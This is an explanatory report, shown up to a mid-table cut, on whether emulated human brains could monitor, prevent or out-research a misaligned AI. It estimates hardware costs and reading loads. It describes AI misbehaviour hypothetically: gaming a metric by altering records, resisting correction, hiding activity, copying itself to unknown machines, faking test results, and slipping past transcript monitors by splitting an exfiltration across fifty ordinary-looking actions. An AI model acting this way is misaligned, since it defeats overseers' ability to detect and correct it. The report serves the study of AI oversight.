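# Could emulated humans stop a misaligned AI, and what tools would they need?

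## What are emulated humans, and what would they be asked to do about a dangerous AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for turning a particular person's brain into a computer program, called an emulation, that thinks and acts as that person would. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have hoped that emulations could stop a dangerous AI, or work out how to make one safe before anybody builds it. No human emulation exists, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still placed work on the human brain at the proof-of-concept stage. Nobody can directly test whether emulations could do either, so the case for and against the idea consists of argument, arithmetic and analogy.

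### From a brain to a running program

The standard description of emulated humans comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They took the word "emulation" from computing, where it means reproducing a system's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, so that the behaviour follows from them. A simulation only has to reproduce the behaviour.

They also defined emulation formally, treating a brain as a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, which also takes in the current inputs I: x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The outputs, such as speech and movement, depend on the state: O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if its own internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Probably no model of a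 brain would strictly meet this definition. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, and small initial errors then grow until the model no longer matches the brain. They therefore suggested a softer test, in which the model's errors only have to stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that passes will do something the person might well have done, though it will not predict what the person does on a particular day.

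Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the author's style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not. A diary holds far too little information to specify its author's brain. This matters a lot for guarding against a dangerous AI, because a new kind of AI will create situations that no diary covers.

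Building an emulation takes three steps. The first is a scan, which at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This records the brain's structure but not its activity, so the person's last thoughts are lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expected some amnesia for the period just before the scan, but they did not expect the person to disappear, since people have recovered from comas and cold-water near-drownings in which brain activity stopped for a while.

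Next, software turns the images into a model. It aligns the slices, traces every neuron, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each one responds. Structure alone doesn't determine many of these values, so researchers use recordings from living brains to narrow them down. How detailed the model must be is unsettled. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most answers fell somewhere between a network of individually firing neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. The builders need to know the parts, the connections and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not how a brain produces a thought. A team could therefore have a working emulation without knowing which parts of the model determine its loyalties.

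Then a computer runs the model, updating every part step by step. A brain normally works with sights, sounds, hormones and muscles, so the operators must also supply a simulated body in a simulated environment, or a robot. If the scan leaves out the spinal cord, which stores some learned control of movement, the emulation might need months of its own time to relearn how to move with a generic replacement.

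The 2008 roadmap ranks the possible results, from a parts list up to a continuation of the original person. Two levels matter most for guarding an AI. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. A "social role-fit emulation" can do every task in some normally human job, and in the limiting case acquaintances could not tell its answers from the original person's. Whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person are separate levels, which matter a lot for how anyone may treat it but much less for whether it can do the work.

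### What changes when a person is software

An emulation is a file plus a computer to run it on, and its owner can do things to it that nobody can do to a biological person.

The owner of an emulation can copy it. Ten computers can run ten emulations of one engineer, each with her training and memories, so nobody has to raise and educate nine more engineers. A group of emulations with the same original is called a copy clan. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation carries on separately from the person scanned and that its own experiences shape it, so members of a clan start out identical and then become different.

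Faster hardware can also run an emulation faster. The speed-up is how many times faster an emulation thinks than a biological human, and subjective time is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 100, a weekend gives an emulation 200 subjective days. Such a speed-up is not guaranteed, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that emulations may run slower than the brains they copy, in which case they could not keep up with the physical world in real time. Speed also doesn't improve the reasoning itself, so a fast emulation of a mediocre chess player would still be a mediocre player, even with more time to think about each move.

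Finally, the owner can pause an emulation, save a snapshot and restart it from that point. In the 2011 conference talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon suggested saving yourself at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting whenever you feel less sharp. She added that Big Brother could use the same method to keep your goals from changing. Restoring a saved state can undo fatigue, a corrupting experience or a justified change of mind, and whoever controls the machine decides whether to restore it.

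### What makes an AI dangerous

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity want. It can do this without malice and without misunderstanding what they want. Suppose a health ministry trains an AGI to reduce the number of recorded cases of a disease, and training leaves the AGI with the number itself as its goal. Curing patients would lower the number, but so would closing the clinics that run the tests, altering the database, or leaving no one alive to catch the disease. Even if it understood what the ministry had meant, a capable system would compare these routes and take whichever worked best. It would also resist repair, since engineers who corrected its goal would let the number rise again. Salamon's general worry was that intelligence with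 goals rearranges the world, more intelligence rearranges it more deeply, and most large rearrangements would kill us.

The dangerous AI here is non-human, meaning that nobody made it by copying a human brain. A language model trained on human writing counts as non-human, for the same reason that the diary model is not the diary's author. Because such an AI is also software, its operators or the AI itself can copy it, speed it up and restart it. Salamon listed copying and speed-up among the reasons to expect AGI to bring rapid change. Emulation therefore removes a disadvantage humans have relative to the AI, but doesn't give them an advantage over it.

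### Three jobs that call for different kinds of power

In this report, an emulated guard is an emulation whose task is to prevent, detect or stop a misaligned AI. That covers several different jobs, including monitoring an AI, understanding how to design one, and keeping everyone else from building one, and discussions of the idea easily shift between them. In the talk abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon proposed that fast and numerous emulations could monitor later, less humanlike AIs. She also proposed that fast researchers would get more thinking done per unit of computing power, and so could rely on theory where slower ones would resort to brute force.

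The first task is prevention, which succeeds if no one anywhere completes a dangerous AI for as long as it remains possible to build one. The guards' opponents are people, working in companies, in governments or perhaps alone. Guards who think a hundred times faster might routinely outwit these people and still fail to stop their work. They would need to know about every large enough cluster of computers and have the legal or physical means to halt the work there, including in countries that never agreed to a halt. The job also has no natural end. Salamon stressed that a world with emulations is unstable, since emulated researchers can design AGI faster than biological ones, and that it ends either in AGI or in some lasting halt to the research. The guards would therefore have to police other emulations too.

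Guards watching an AI that already exists need to match its abilities more closely. They succeed if they notice that something is wrong and stop every running copy before the harm becomes irreparable. This requires access to the AI's activity and preferably its internal workings, authority over the hardware, and enough understanding to recognise a harmful plan. Speed helps, because a guard with a speed-up of 100 has nearly seventeen hours to read a log in ten minutes of calendar time. But the power the guards need rises with the AI's ability, and a misaligned AI has reason to hide what it is doing. They need much more power if the AI has copied itself onto machines whose location nobody knows.

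Solving alignment before the AI exists means finding a method that gives an AGI goals its makers would endorse. The method has to work on the first system strong enough to resist correction, and the people who build that system have to use it. This takes research ability and time, but it doesn't require controlling territory, having access to an off switch, or out-arguing or overpowering a hostile machine. This task suits emulations best, and Salamon and Carl Shulman built their case on it. They argued that speeding up emulations would turn a lead of a few calendar years into a much longer period of subjective research time. The plan depends on somebody holding that lead. If a rival finishes an AGI first, or ignores the method, the research will have been in vain, and the guards will have to return to prevention or shutdown with less time than before.

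### What "reliably" demands

A machine that works 99 times in 100 often counts as reliable because someone can fix the one failure. A failure against a misaligned AGI may leave nobody able to fix anything, so safety depends on the chance of never failing, which falls quickly as the number of attempts grows.

Suppose emulated guards face 100 attempts to build or release a dangerous AI. They have a 99% chance of stopping each one, and the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of stopping all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

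0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Guards this good would more likely than not let at least one attempt through. If they stopped 99.9% of attempts, their chance of stopping all hundred would rise to about 90%. For a 99% chance, they could miss only about one attempt in 10,000. A hundred attempts is a plausible number for prevention, since ten serious projects a year would reach it in a decade.

Real attempts would not be independent, which could raise or lower the chance of a clean record. If one hidden fact about the guards decided every case, they would either stop all 100 attempts or fail at the first, and the chance of a clean record would go back up to 99%. If the opponent learned from each failure, the chance would fall, because later attempts would be better than earlier ones. Dependence does the most damage to backups, so a copy clan may provide very little redundancy even though it has many guards.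 Two different guards who each miss one attempt in ten, for unrelated reasons, will both miss only one in a hundred. If the second guard is a copy of the first with the same blind spot, the pair will still miss one in ten.

Practice does not fully solve this. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a workshop summary, reports Sandberg's view that the worst case is an AI that works reasonably well until some turning point, then becomes dangerous in a way nobody can avoid. The guards' record before that point would be weak evidence of how they would do after it. Sandberg wanted people to meet the dangers earlier, while the AI is still weak enough to manage. Alignment researchers face a form of the same difficulty, because they may get only one attempt that counts, on a system stronger than any they have tested.

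### Where the hope came from

The idea had a following by 2009. *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a blog post about that autumn's New York conference on the prospect of greater-than-human machine intelligence, mentions a discussion of emulation and AGI as two somewhat competing routes. According to Salamon, an informal poll of workshop participants at the Summit found that the "vast majority" thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. Her abstract doesn't give a count or the wording of the question. The participants were also not a random sample, so the poll shows little more than that the hope was popular in one small community.

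Salamon and Shulman presented an argument for this hope at AGI-11, a 2011 research conference. Both then worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, which released the talk (MIRI, 2014). Salamon judged humanity's chances "probably better" with emulations than without. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. She concluded only that the strategy was worth investigating.

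In March 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, held a workshop on the subject. The event page, Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety*, listed four questions: how a fast link between brains and AI would affect safety, whether an emulation could improve itself explosively, whether emulation research would hasten dangerous AI, and whether merging humans with machines would help. Wiley records more disagreement than answers. Randal Koene, the foundation's chairman, asked whether emulation would let humanity keep pace with AI or would make things worse, for instance by giving one emulated bad actor enormous power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also helped found organisations that study catastrophic risk, doubted that it would let humanity keep pace. He said that little could have kept horses competitive with cars. The comparison is a reason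 to doubt that emulations could compete with an AI year after year. It applies less to emulations that do alignment research before the AI arrives, because their work could influence the AI's design, whereas horses had no part in designing cars.

Sandberg and Koene thought emulation research would not necessarily help AI developers much, because researchers can copy a brain's low-level machinery without learning the algorithms it runs. Wiley himself called this unclear. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite, but accepts that racing to finish an emulation might make sense if another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms.

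By 2023 many people expected AGI sooner, and the question had become more urgent. That May the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire. Its report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a way to get software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". According to the report, the strategy would work only if AGI does not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can speed up emulation a great deal, and the acceleration does not create other dangers. The participants did not settle whether those conditions hold. The report also suggests that emulations could support oversight of AI, help solve alignment and give humans a competitive edge over AGI, but it does not address whether one kind of emulation could do all three.

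About sixty people came to the sequel in Berkeley in May 2024. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that one working group described emulations as "aligned by default", and that a table listed solving alignment as a benefit of faithful emulation, on the grounds that sufficiently faithful humans are aligned with humans. That reasoning shows that a good copy is about as safe as the person copied, but not that the person is safe, especially with a thousand copies and a large speed-up. Salamon was more careful in 2011, when she showed a slide of soldiers marching as she said that emulations would have our values and that this had its downsides. The Berkeley table also lists the risk that emulation takes longer than AGI, and the participants did not all agree on costs or dates.

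Both Foresight meetings dealt mostly with how to build an emulation and little with what it would do afterwards. The top-voted project of 2023, which won a $3,000 grant, compared brain-imaging methods, and none of the eight proposals that year described how an emulation would guard against a dangerous AI. Maria Avramidou of Oxford came closer to that question in a 2024 talk on value drift, the gradual change in what a mind cares about. She argued that a successful emulation would start out with human values, so nobody would have to write them down, and that how those values changed would depend on the environment its operators built for it.

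## How much power would speed and copying give emulated humans?

Salamon and Shulman's 2011 argument for emulation begins with an arms race to build AGI. Each group has a reason to skip safety work, because a group that stops to do it may lose. A group with a long enough lead has time for it. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. Suppose the leader in an AI race has a similar head start, gets emulation first and owns enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a human thinks. The emulations would then have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At a hundredfold speed-up they would have 400 years, and even a three-month lead would give them 250 at a thousandfold.

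An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would do 4,000 years of work in four years. An ordinary institute with a thousand staff does as much, but none of them can build on a result that a colleague will only reach next year. The emulation's years would be consecutive, which matters more than their number, because it could follow a long chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. At that speed, the 228 years between Newton publishing his mechanics in 1687 and Einstein completing general relativity in 1915 would fit into twelve weeks.

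Salamon also thought that emulations' speed would make AI programs easier to watch. When computers get twice as fast, an AI experiment runs twice as fast, and a biological supervisor has half as long to notice that it is going wrong. An emulated supervisor would speed up along with the experiment because it also runs on computers. She cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of her institute, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. For emulations, she said, this decline would stop. Emulations would keep pace with hardware, but AI programs also improve when somebody finds a better algorithm, which does not speed up an emulated brain.

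Salamon made the 4,000 years conditional on there being a lot of hardware. She didn't say how much.

### The hardware budget

A simple formula gives a first answer:

copies × speed-up = total computing power ÷ power needed for one emulation at human speed

Computing power here means the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that the computer can do per second. The right-hand side is the number of emulations it can run at human speed. The owner can also run fewer emulations at higher speed. For example, a computer that runs 100 emulations at human speed could instead run ten at ten times human speed, or one at a hundred times.

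A reasonable figure for the total computing power is 2×10^20 operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at over 10^20, and they reported plans to roughly double it. A cluster ten times larger would multiply every result by ten. The computing power needed to run one emulation is much less certain, so the table uses three values for it.

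| Operations per second for one emulation | Human-speed copies | Copies at a thousandfold speed-up | Subjective person-years in a four-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 200,000 | 200 | 800,000 |
| 10^18 | 200 | None; one copy reaches 200-fold | 800 |
| 10^22 | None; one copy runs at 1/50 speed | None | 0.08 (29 days) |

If an emulation needs 10^15 operations a second, Salamon's scenario works as described, and the leader could give 200 researchers 4,000 subjective years each. At 10^18, the cluster could give one researcher 800 subjective years, or 200 researchers four years each. Speeding up even one researcher a thousandfold would take five clusters. At 10^22, the whole cluster could run one emulation for only 29 subjective days in four calendar years, so any biological colleague would get more done.

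The economist Robin Hanson relies on a similar trade-off in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of emulations. He takes the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, and he treats a thousandfold speed-up as typical. The Foresight Institute's summary of his 2023 talk describes a world in which most emulations are copies of the most productive humans and work long hours for subsistence wages. Wages would be that low because an employer could make another copy of a good worker whenever the pay exceeded the rent on a computer, and competition would push the pay down to that rent. But Hanson assumes that emulations are affordable and works out what would follow, so his scenario is not evidence that they would be cheap.

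### Matching a person is cheaper than emulating one

All three computing requirements in the table appear in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, each for a model with a different level of detail. The model that needs 10^15 operations a second lumps the brain's neurons into 100 million groups and updates the connections between groups 100 times a second. The 10^18 model has individually firing neurons with 10^15 connections, updated 1,000 times a second. The 10^22 model divides the neurons into 10^15 small compartments and recalculates the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs debatable and claimed accuracy only to an order of magnitude. The 10^18 figure looks a little low even on those inputs, because they allowed ten operations per update, which would make it 10^19.

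The lowest figure is the least supported estimate of the computing power an emulation needs. According to AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, the three levels of detail that the roadmap's workshop participants found most plausible need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. At 10^25, the cluster would run one emulation 50,000 times slower than a person.

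The figure of 10^15 operations a second is better supported as an estimate of what it takes to match the brain's performance on tasks than of what it takes to emulate a particular person. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match that performance, given the right software. He found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 plausible and thought it less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed. His main method starts from the brain's mechanisms, but only in the detail needed to reproduce its performance, and he noted that the most efficient software might work quite differently. But an emulation has to preserve a particular person's memories and loyalties, so its builders can't replace the brain's methods with ones that need less computation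 unless they know that the person survives the change.

Carlsmith's estimate therefore fits a human-level AI better than an emulated guard, and the AI would probably need less computing power. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, similarly distinguishes copying the brain's goals or algorithms from simulating its biology in detail. It calls detailed simulation "computationally highly inefficient".

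The newer estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues, for two simplified models, are also well above 10^15 operations a second. In the simpler model, each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The more detailed one gives each neuron five compartments with explicit ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that simulating a human brain with these models would take a large cluster, but no more than one like Colossus. A single H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of thousands of them has a peak thousands of times Carlsmith's figure.

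Both models also leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so these emulations could not form new memories. An emulated researcher couldn't use a 4,000-year head start, or even finish a long book, without them. Modeling these changes would take more computing power, but nobody knows how much more.

Better simulation methods could reduce the computation an emulation needs. Most simulators recalculate every synapse at every time step, although most synapses are idle at any moment. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, which Zanichelli and colleagues think could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the two methods to be about equally fast for simulating a brain, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses is nearly always receiving a signal. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that the savings could shrink in large, densely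 connected networks where many neurons fire.

My reading of these estimates would be that 10^18 is an optimistic but defensible cost for one emulation, and that 10^15 is not.

### Memory limits copies and communication limits speed

The formula treats copies and speed as interchangeable, but each copy also needs its own memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain modelled as individually firing neurons takes up 8,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 200,000 of them have 16,000 terabytes, enough for two copies. The formula gives 200 copies, at 10^18 operations a second each. Copies of the same person could share one map of the connections, which is about half the data, but each would still need its own changing state, so sharing would only make room for a third copy. The owner could store more copies on disk and run them in turns, though most of them would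 be paused at any given time.

With so little room for copies, the owner might prefer to run one or two very fast, but communication between processors would then become the problem. A typical simulator advances the brain in steps of 100 microseconds. The processors calculate one step and share data on which neurons have fired before starting the next. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds to do this. At a hundredfold speed-up they have one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross a fast computer network. At a thousandfold they have a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels thirty metres, less than the length of a large computer hall. Adding processors would reduce the arithmetic each one does, but it wouldn't shorten the distance the messages travel.

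Engineers have some ways around this. They can put neurons that exchange many signals on the same chip, and send only the time and place of each signal. They can also use the brain's own delays. If a signal takes a millisecond to travel between two regions of a real brain, the simulator has ten steps to deliver it. So physics doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up, but it would probably take compact, purpose-built hardware rather than just a bigger rented cluster.

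Simulations so far have run far below these speeds. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2006 model of 22 million neurons that took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Its processors began to lose time to overhead when it ran on 8,192 of them. A human-scale model from 2024 used 14,000 graphics processors and ran up to about 120 times slower than a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom attributed much of the slowness to researchers' tendency to build the largest model their computer can handle, and they expected even early emulations to run close to human speed. That seems reasonable to me, but it is far short of a thousandfold speedup.

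At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant said that estimates of the cost of emulation often overlook communication. He put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars for each gigabit per second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the bandwidth between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that comes to about 240 times more arithmetic and five times more communication. This weakens Salamon's argument about supervision, because an AI program that needs less communication than a brain would gain more from new hardware than the emulation supervising it would.

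### Some of the work still happens at ordinary speed

Even a very fast mind has to wait for slow things. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which nine are thinking and one is work that cannot go any faster. A thousandfold speed-up reduces the nine years of thinking to a little over three days. The project still takes a year and three days, so it finishes only about ten times sooner. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work runs at ordinary speed and the rest runs s times faster, then

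overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/s)

If 10% of the work has to happen at ordinary speed, even infinitely fast emulations would shorten the project at most tenfold, so Salamon's four-year head start would be worth about 40 years of ordinary research. If the share is 1%, a thousandfold speed-up shortens the project about 91-fold, and if it is 0.1%, about 500-fold.

AI research would still have to wait for chips to be made, for biological humans to give approval and, above all, for the systems under study to be trained. A 30-day training run would last 82 subjective years for a researcher sped up a thousandfold. The researcher could pause until it finished to avoid boredom, but the result would arrive no earlier. Similarly, thinking faster would not have let Einstein confirm general relativity sooner, because astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to measure how the sun bends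 starlight. Emulations would also compete with the experiments for hardware.

The "subjectively slower computers" that Salamon welcomed would give a supervisor more time to inspect an AI experiment, but they would also make a researcher wait longer for the answer. She suggests that fast researchers could rely on theory instead of brute force, which would help to the extent that people can solve alignment that way. Today's developers mostly learn what a trained system will do by training and testing it, so I doubt the slow share would be anywhere near 0.1%.

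Turchin expects even less from speed in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a draft proposal for using an emulated person to police AI worldwide. He writes that running the emulation 1,000 times faster would multiply its performance by roughly log(1000), and he counts this as a safety advantage because people could still understand and control it. He doesn't derive this figure or specify the base of the logarithm. The multiplier would be 3 in base 10, about 7 with natural logarithms, and about 10 in base 2, so a four-year head start would be worth between 12 and 40 years.

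Turchin's logarithmic formula fails at low speeds in any base. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula implies that an emulation running at human speed would get nothing done. Adding 1 to the result fixes that, but whether returns are logarithmic depends on the task. An emulation that reads a thousand times faster gets through a thousand times as many pages of logs, so the formula is wrong for reading. But if the emulation is searching blindly for a proof, and each further step multiplies the possibilities by ten, a thousand times more thinking takes it only three steps further, which is the logarithm in base 10. Research includes both kinds of work, and I don't see a reason to expect one law to cover all of it.

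### Copies have to keep each other informed

Salamon expected many copies of one person to have fewer coordination problems than a group of strangers. But a copy doesn't know what another copy has discovered until somebody tells it.

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping up with one colleague takes 12 minutes of a 40-hour week, or 0.5% of working time. In a team of 100, everyone spends about half the week keeping up, so the team does the work of about 50 people. In a team of 200, everyone has almost no time for anything else. Real organisations avoid this by dividing into groups, so that most employees never need to talk to each other, but some discoveries then reach the people who need them late or not at all. Members of a copy clan may also waste effort by trying the same ideas in the same order.

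Differences in speed make coordination harder. If an emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological human asks its biological manager a question and gets an answer in ten minutes, it has waited about a week of its own time. The manager could let it act without asking, but then the humans lose much of their control over it. If it has to ask, each question adds to the part of the project that runs at ordinary human speed.

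Copies need much less coordination when the work divides cleanly. Two hundred copies who each read different logs barely need to talk, unlike copies working on one proof, who need to talk constantly. Monitoring should therefore be one of the tasks that benefit most from copying.

### Reading everything that 30,000 AI agents write

Take 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, which is the number Anthropic reported in September 2026. The number of human-speed readers needed to keep up with them is

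readers = agents × writing speed ÷ reading speed

An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute. An agent's writing speed depends on the model and the task, so I'll assume a round 40 words a second, or 2,400 a minute. At that speed, it would take ten people to keep up with one agent's writing, and 300,000 people to keep up with 30,000 agents. Together, those agents would write about 100 billion words a day, the length of about a million novels.

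The number of readers needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agents spend nine-tenths of their time waiting for other programs, 30,000 readers are enough. If the agents write continuously, and the text is mostly computer code that takes ten times as long to check as prose takes to read, three million are needed. These numbers assume that the readers never rest. With eight-hour shifts, the owner needs three times as many, or can restart each reader from a rested saved state at the end of its shift. But a restarted reader has forgotten everything it read, so it would not connect something suspicious on Thursday with something odd on Monday unless it had left itself good notes.

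If each emulation needs 10^15 operations a second, 300,000 readers would need one and a half of the clusters in the hardware budget. A company that can run 30,000 agents might manage that. At 10^18 operations a second, they would need 1,500 clusters. A company with only one cluster could run 200 readers, who could read one word in every 1,500. The memory limit would reduce the number of copies further, to two or three, and these would have to run very fast to do all the reading.

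A group of 300,000 readers at human speed and a group of 300 at a thousand times that speed would get through the same amount of text, but the faster readers could react sooner. If an agent pauses for ten seconds before carrying out an action, a reader running a thousand times faster has almost three subjective hours to decide whether to stop it, while a human-speed reader has time to read about 40 words. Salamon was right that speed and copies would make monitoring easier, but at the more realistic costs the readers would still miss nearly all of the text.

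The readers could instead read a random sample. Suppose the 200 readers divide the agents' output into transcripts of 10,000 words, choose some at random and read those in full. They would get through about 6,900 a day out of 10.4 million. That is enough to catch common problems. If one transcript in a hundred showed an agent faking its test results, the readers would see around 69 cases on the first day. Random selection also prevents the agents from knowing which transcripts will be read and behaving well only in those.

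Sampling works badly for rare problems. If the readers find nothing wrong in 6,900 transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 2,300 is bad, which still allows 4,500 bad transcripts a day. A plan that needs to succeed only once may show up in only one transcript, which has a one in 1,500 chance of being read. The plan would have to show up in about 4,500 transcripts before the readers had a 95% chance of catching it.

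The readers would do better by choosing which transcripts to read. Suppose only one transcript in 1,500 involves an action that is hard to undo, such as sending money or changing who has access to a computer. Then 200 readers could read all of those transcripts before the actions went ahead. They would need a reliable way to pick them out, and they would miss any harm that began in a transcript that looked unimportant. They could also miss harm that no single transcript reveals. If fifty agents each copied one ordinary-looking file to the same outside computer, a reader might approve each of the fifty transcripts.

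## Could faster and more numerous human minds beat an AI that reasons better?

A guard can read every word an AI writes and still approve a harmful plan because the guard didn't understand it. More readers and more time help only if a human mind could eventually understand the plan. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass a human one.

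### Speed, numbers and quality

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

Emulated minds could be run faster and copied in large numbers, but speed is usually more useful. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups have an advantage when their members know different things, but copies of one person start out knowing nearly the same things.

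Bostrom also set a high bar for a group to count as a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, Leo and Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, gives his standard, which is that the group must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Those existing systems include the world's scientists, who number in the millions. Two hundred emulated researchers working at human speed would be comparable to a good research institute, so they would not meet this standard.

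Quality of reasoning is harder to define than speed or numbers. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence and never properly discusses what the word means. This section needs only a narrower idea, the quality gap, which is the difference in how well two sides reason when they have the same amount of time and the same number of minds. The gap can vary from task to task. Its size is how much extra time, or how many extra people, the weaker side would need to do as well, though on some tasks no amount may be enough.

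### How far extra time can go

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something else. He argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so they all have the same indirect reach, and the form may not matter in the end. Fast emulations that couldn't solve a problem could invent a better mind to solve it. This doesn't help emulated guards much, because the better mind would probably be an AGI, and the guards would have to know how to make it safe before they could rely on it.

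A person with enough paper can also carry out any computation one step at a time, including an AI's. But Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's performance would take 10^15 operations a second. An emulation with a thousandfold speed-up, doing one operation per subjective second, would need 10^12 calendar seconds, or about 32,000 years, to reproduce one second of thinking by an AI running at that rate. Even then, the emulation might not understand why the answer was right.

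Time and numbers do much better when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time, and five thousand will do so 99% of the time. A mediocre but persistent team could therefore match a brilliant one. But more attempts don't help if each has no chance of success, or if copies only repeat each other's attempts. The team also has to recognise a success. Researchers can check a mathematical proof line by line, but they can't check in the same way that a design will keep an AI safe in situations nobody has tried.

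The history of science gives some evidence of how much adding researchers speeds up progress. A commenter on the reading-group post claimed to have found, using four lists of significant advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output would have stayed roughly level. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a field can't absorb most of what its members publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One said that the first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires, while a publishable experiment some years later needed a stack of precisely placed layers.

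The commenter didn't post the data, and a list of great advances may have room for only so many per century, which would produce the same pattern. If the trouble is organisation, one very fast emulated researcher who reads the whole field could avoid it, but if the remaining problems are harder, that researcher would face them too.

### Ideas that may stay out of reach

Bostrom uses an analogy with other animals to argue that speed and numbers might not make up for worse reasoning. A thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years would not prove a theorem about prime numbers, because no chimpanzee can represent the problem. Similarly, a better mind might solve problems that no human can represent.

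One objection is that much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from culture. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post critical of Bostrom's book, argues that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another to plan together, which makes individual and collective intelligence hard to separate. Bostrom had pointed to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have no large civilisation behind them but are still far more skilled than other apes. This is decent evidence that brain design matters, but it doesn't show whether there is a similar step above humans. With language and writing, people may already be able to represent any problem, given time.

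Even then the time could be too long. Suppose an idea depends on noticing how several facts out of 50 fit together, and a researcher can check only one combination a minute. Checking all 1,225 pairs would take about 20 hours. Checking all 2.1 million groups of five would take nearly 18 working years, or about a week of calendar time at a thousandfold speed-up. Checking all 10 billion groups of ten would take 86 calendar years even at that speed. Real researchers don't search blindly, so this example exaggerates the difficulty. But a mind that can consider ten things together might still have ideas that a much faster mind, limited to five, would not reach in time.

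*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists ways that minds running on computers, including emulations ("uploads"), could outperform biological humans. It groups these advantages into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. The table sorts the main ones by how well emulations and the AI could each use them, assuming that nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it.

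| Advantage | Non-human AI | Emulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster hardware | Thinks faster | Think faster, probably at a higher cost per mind |
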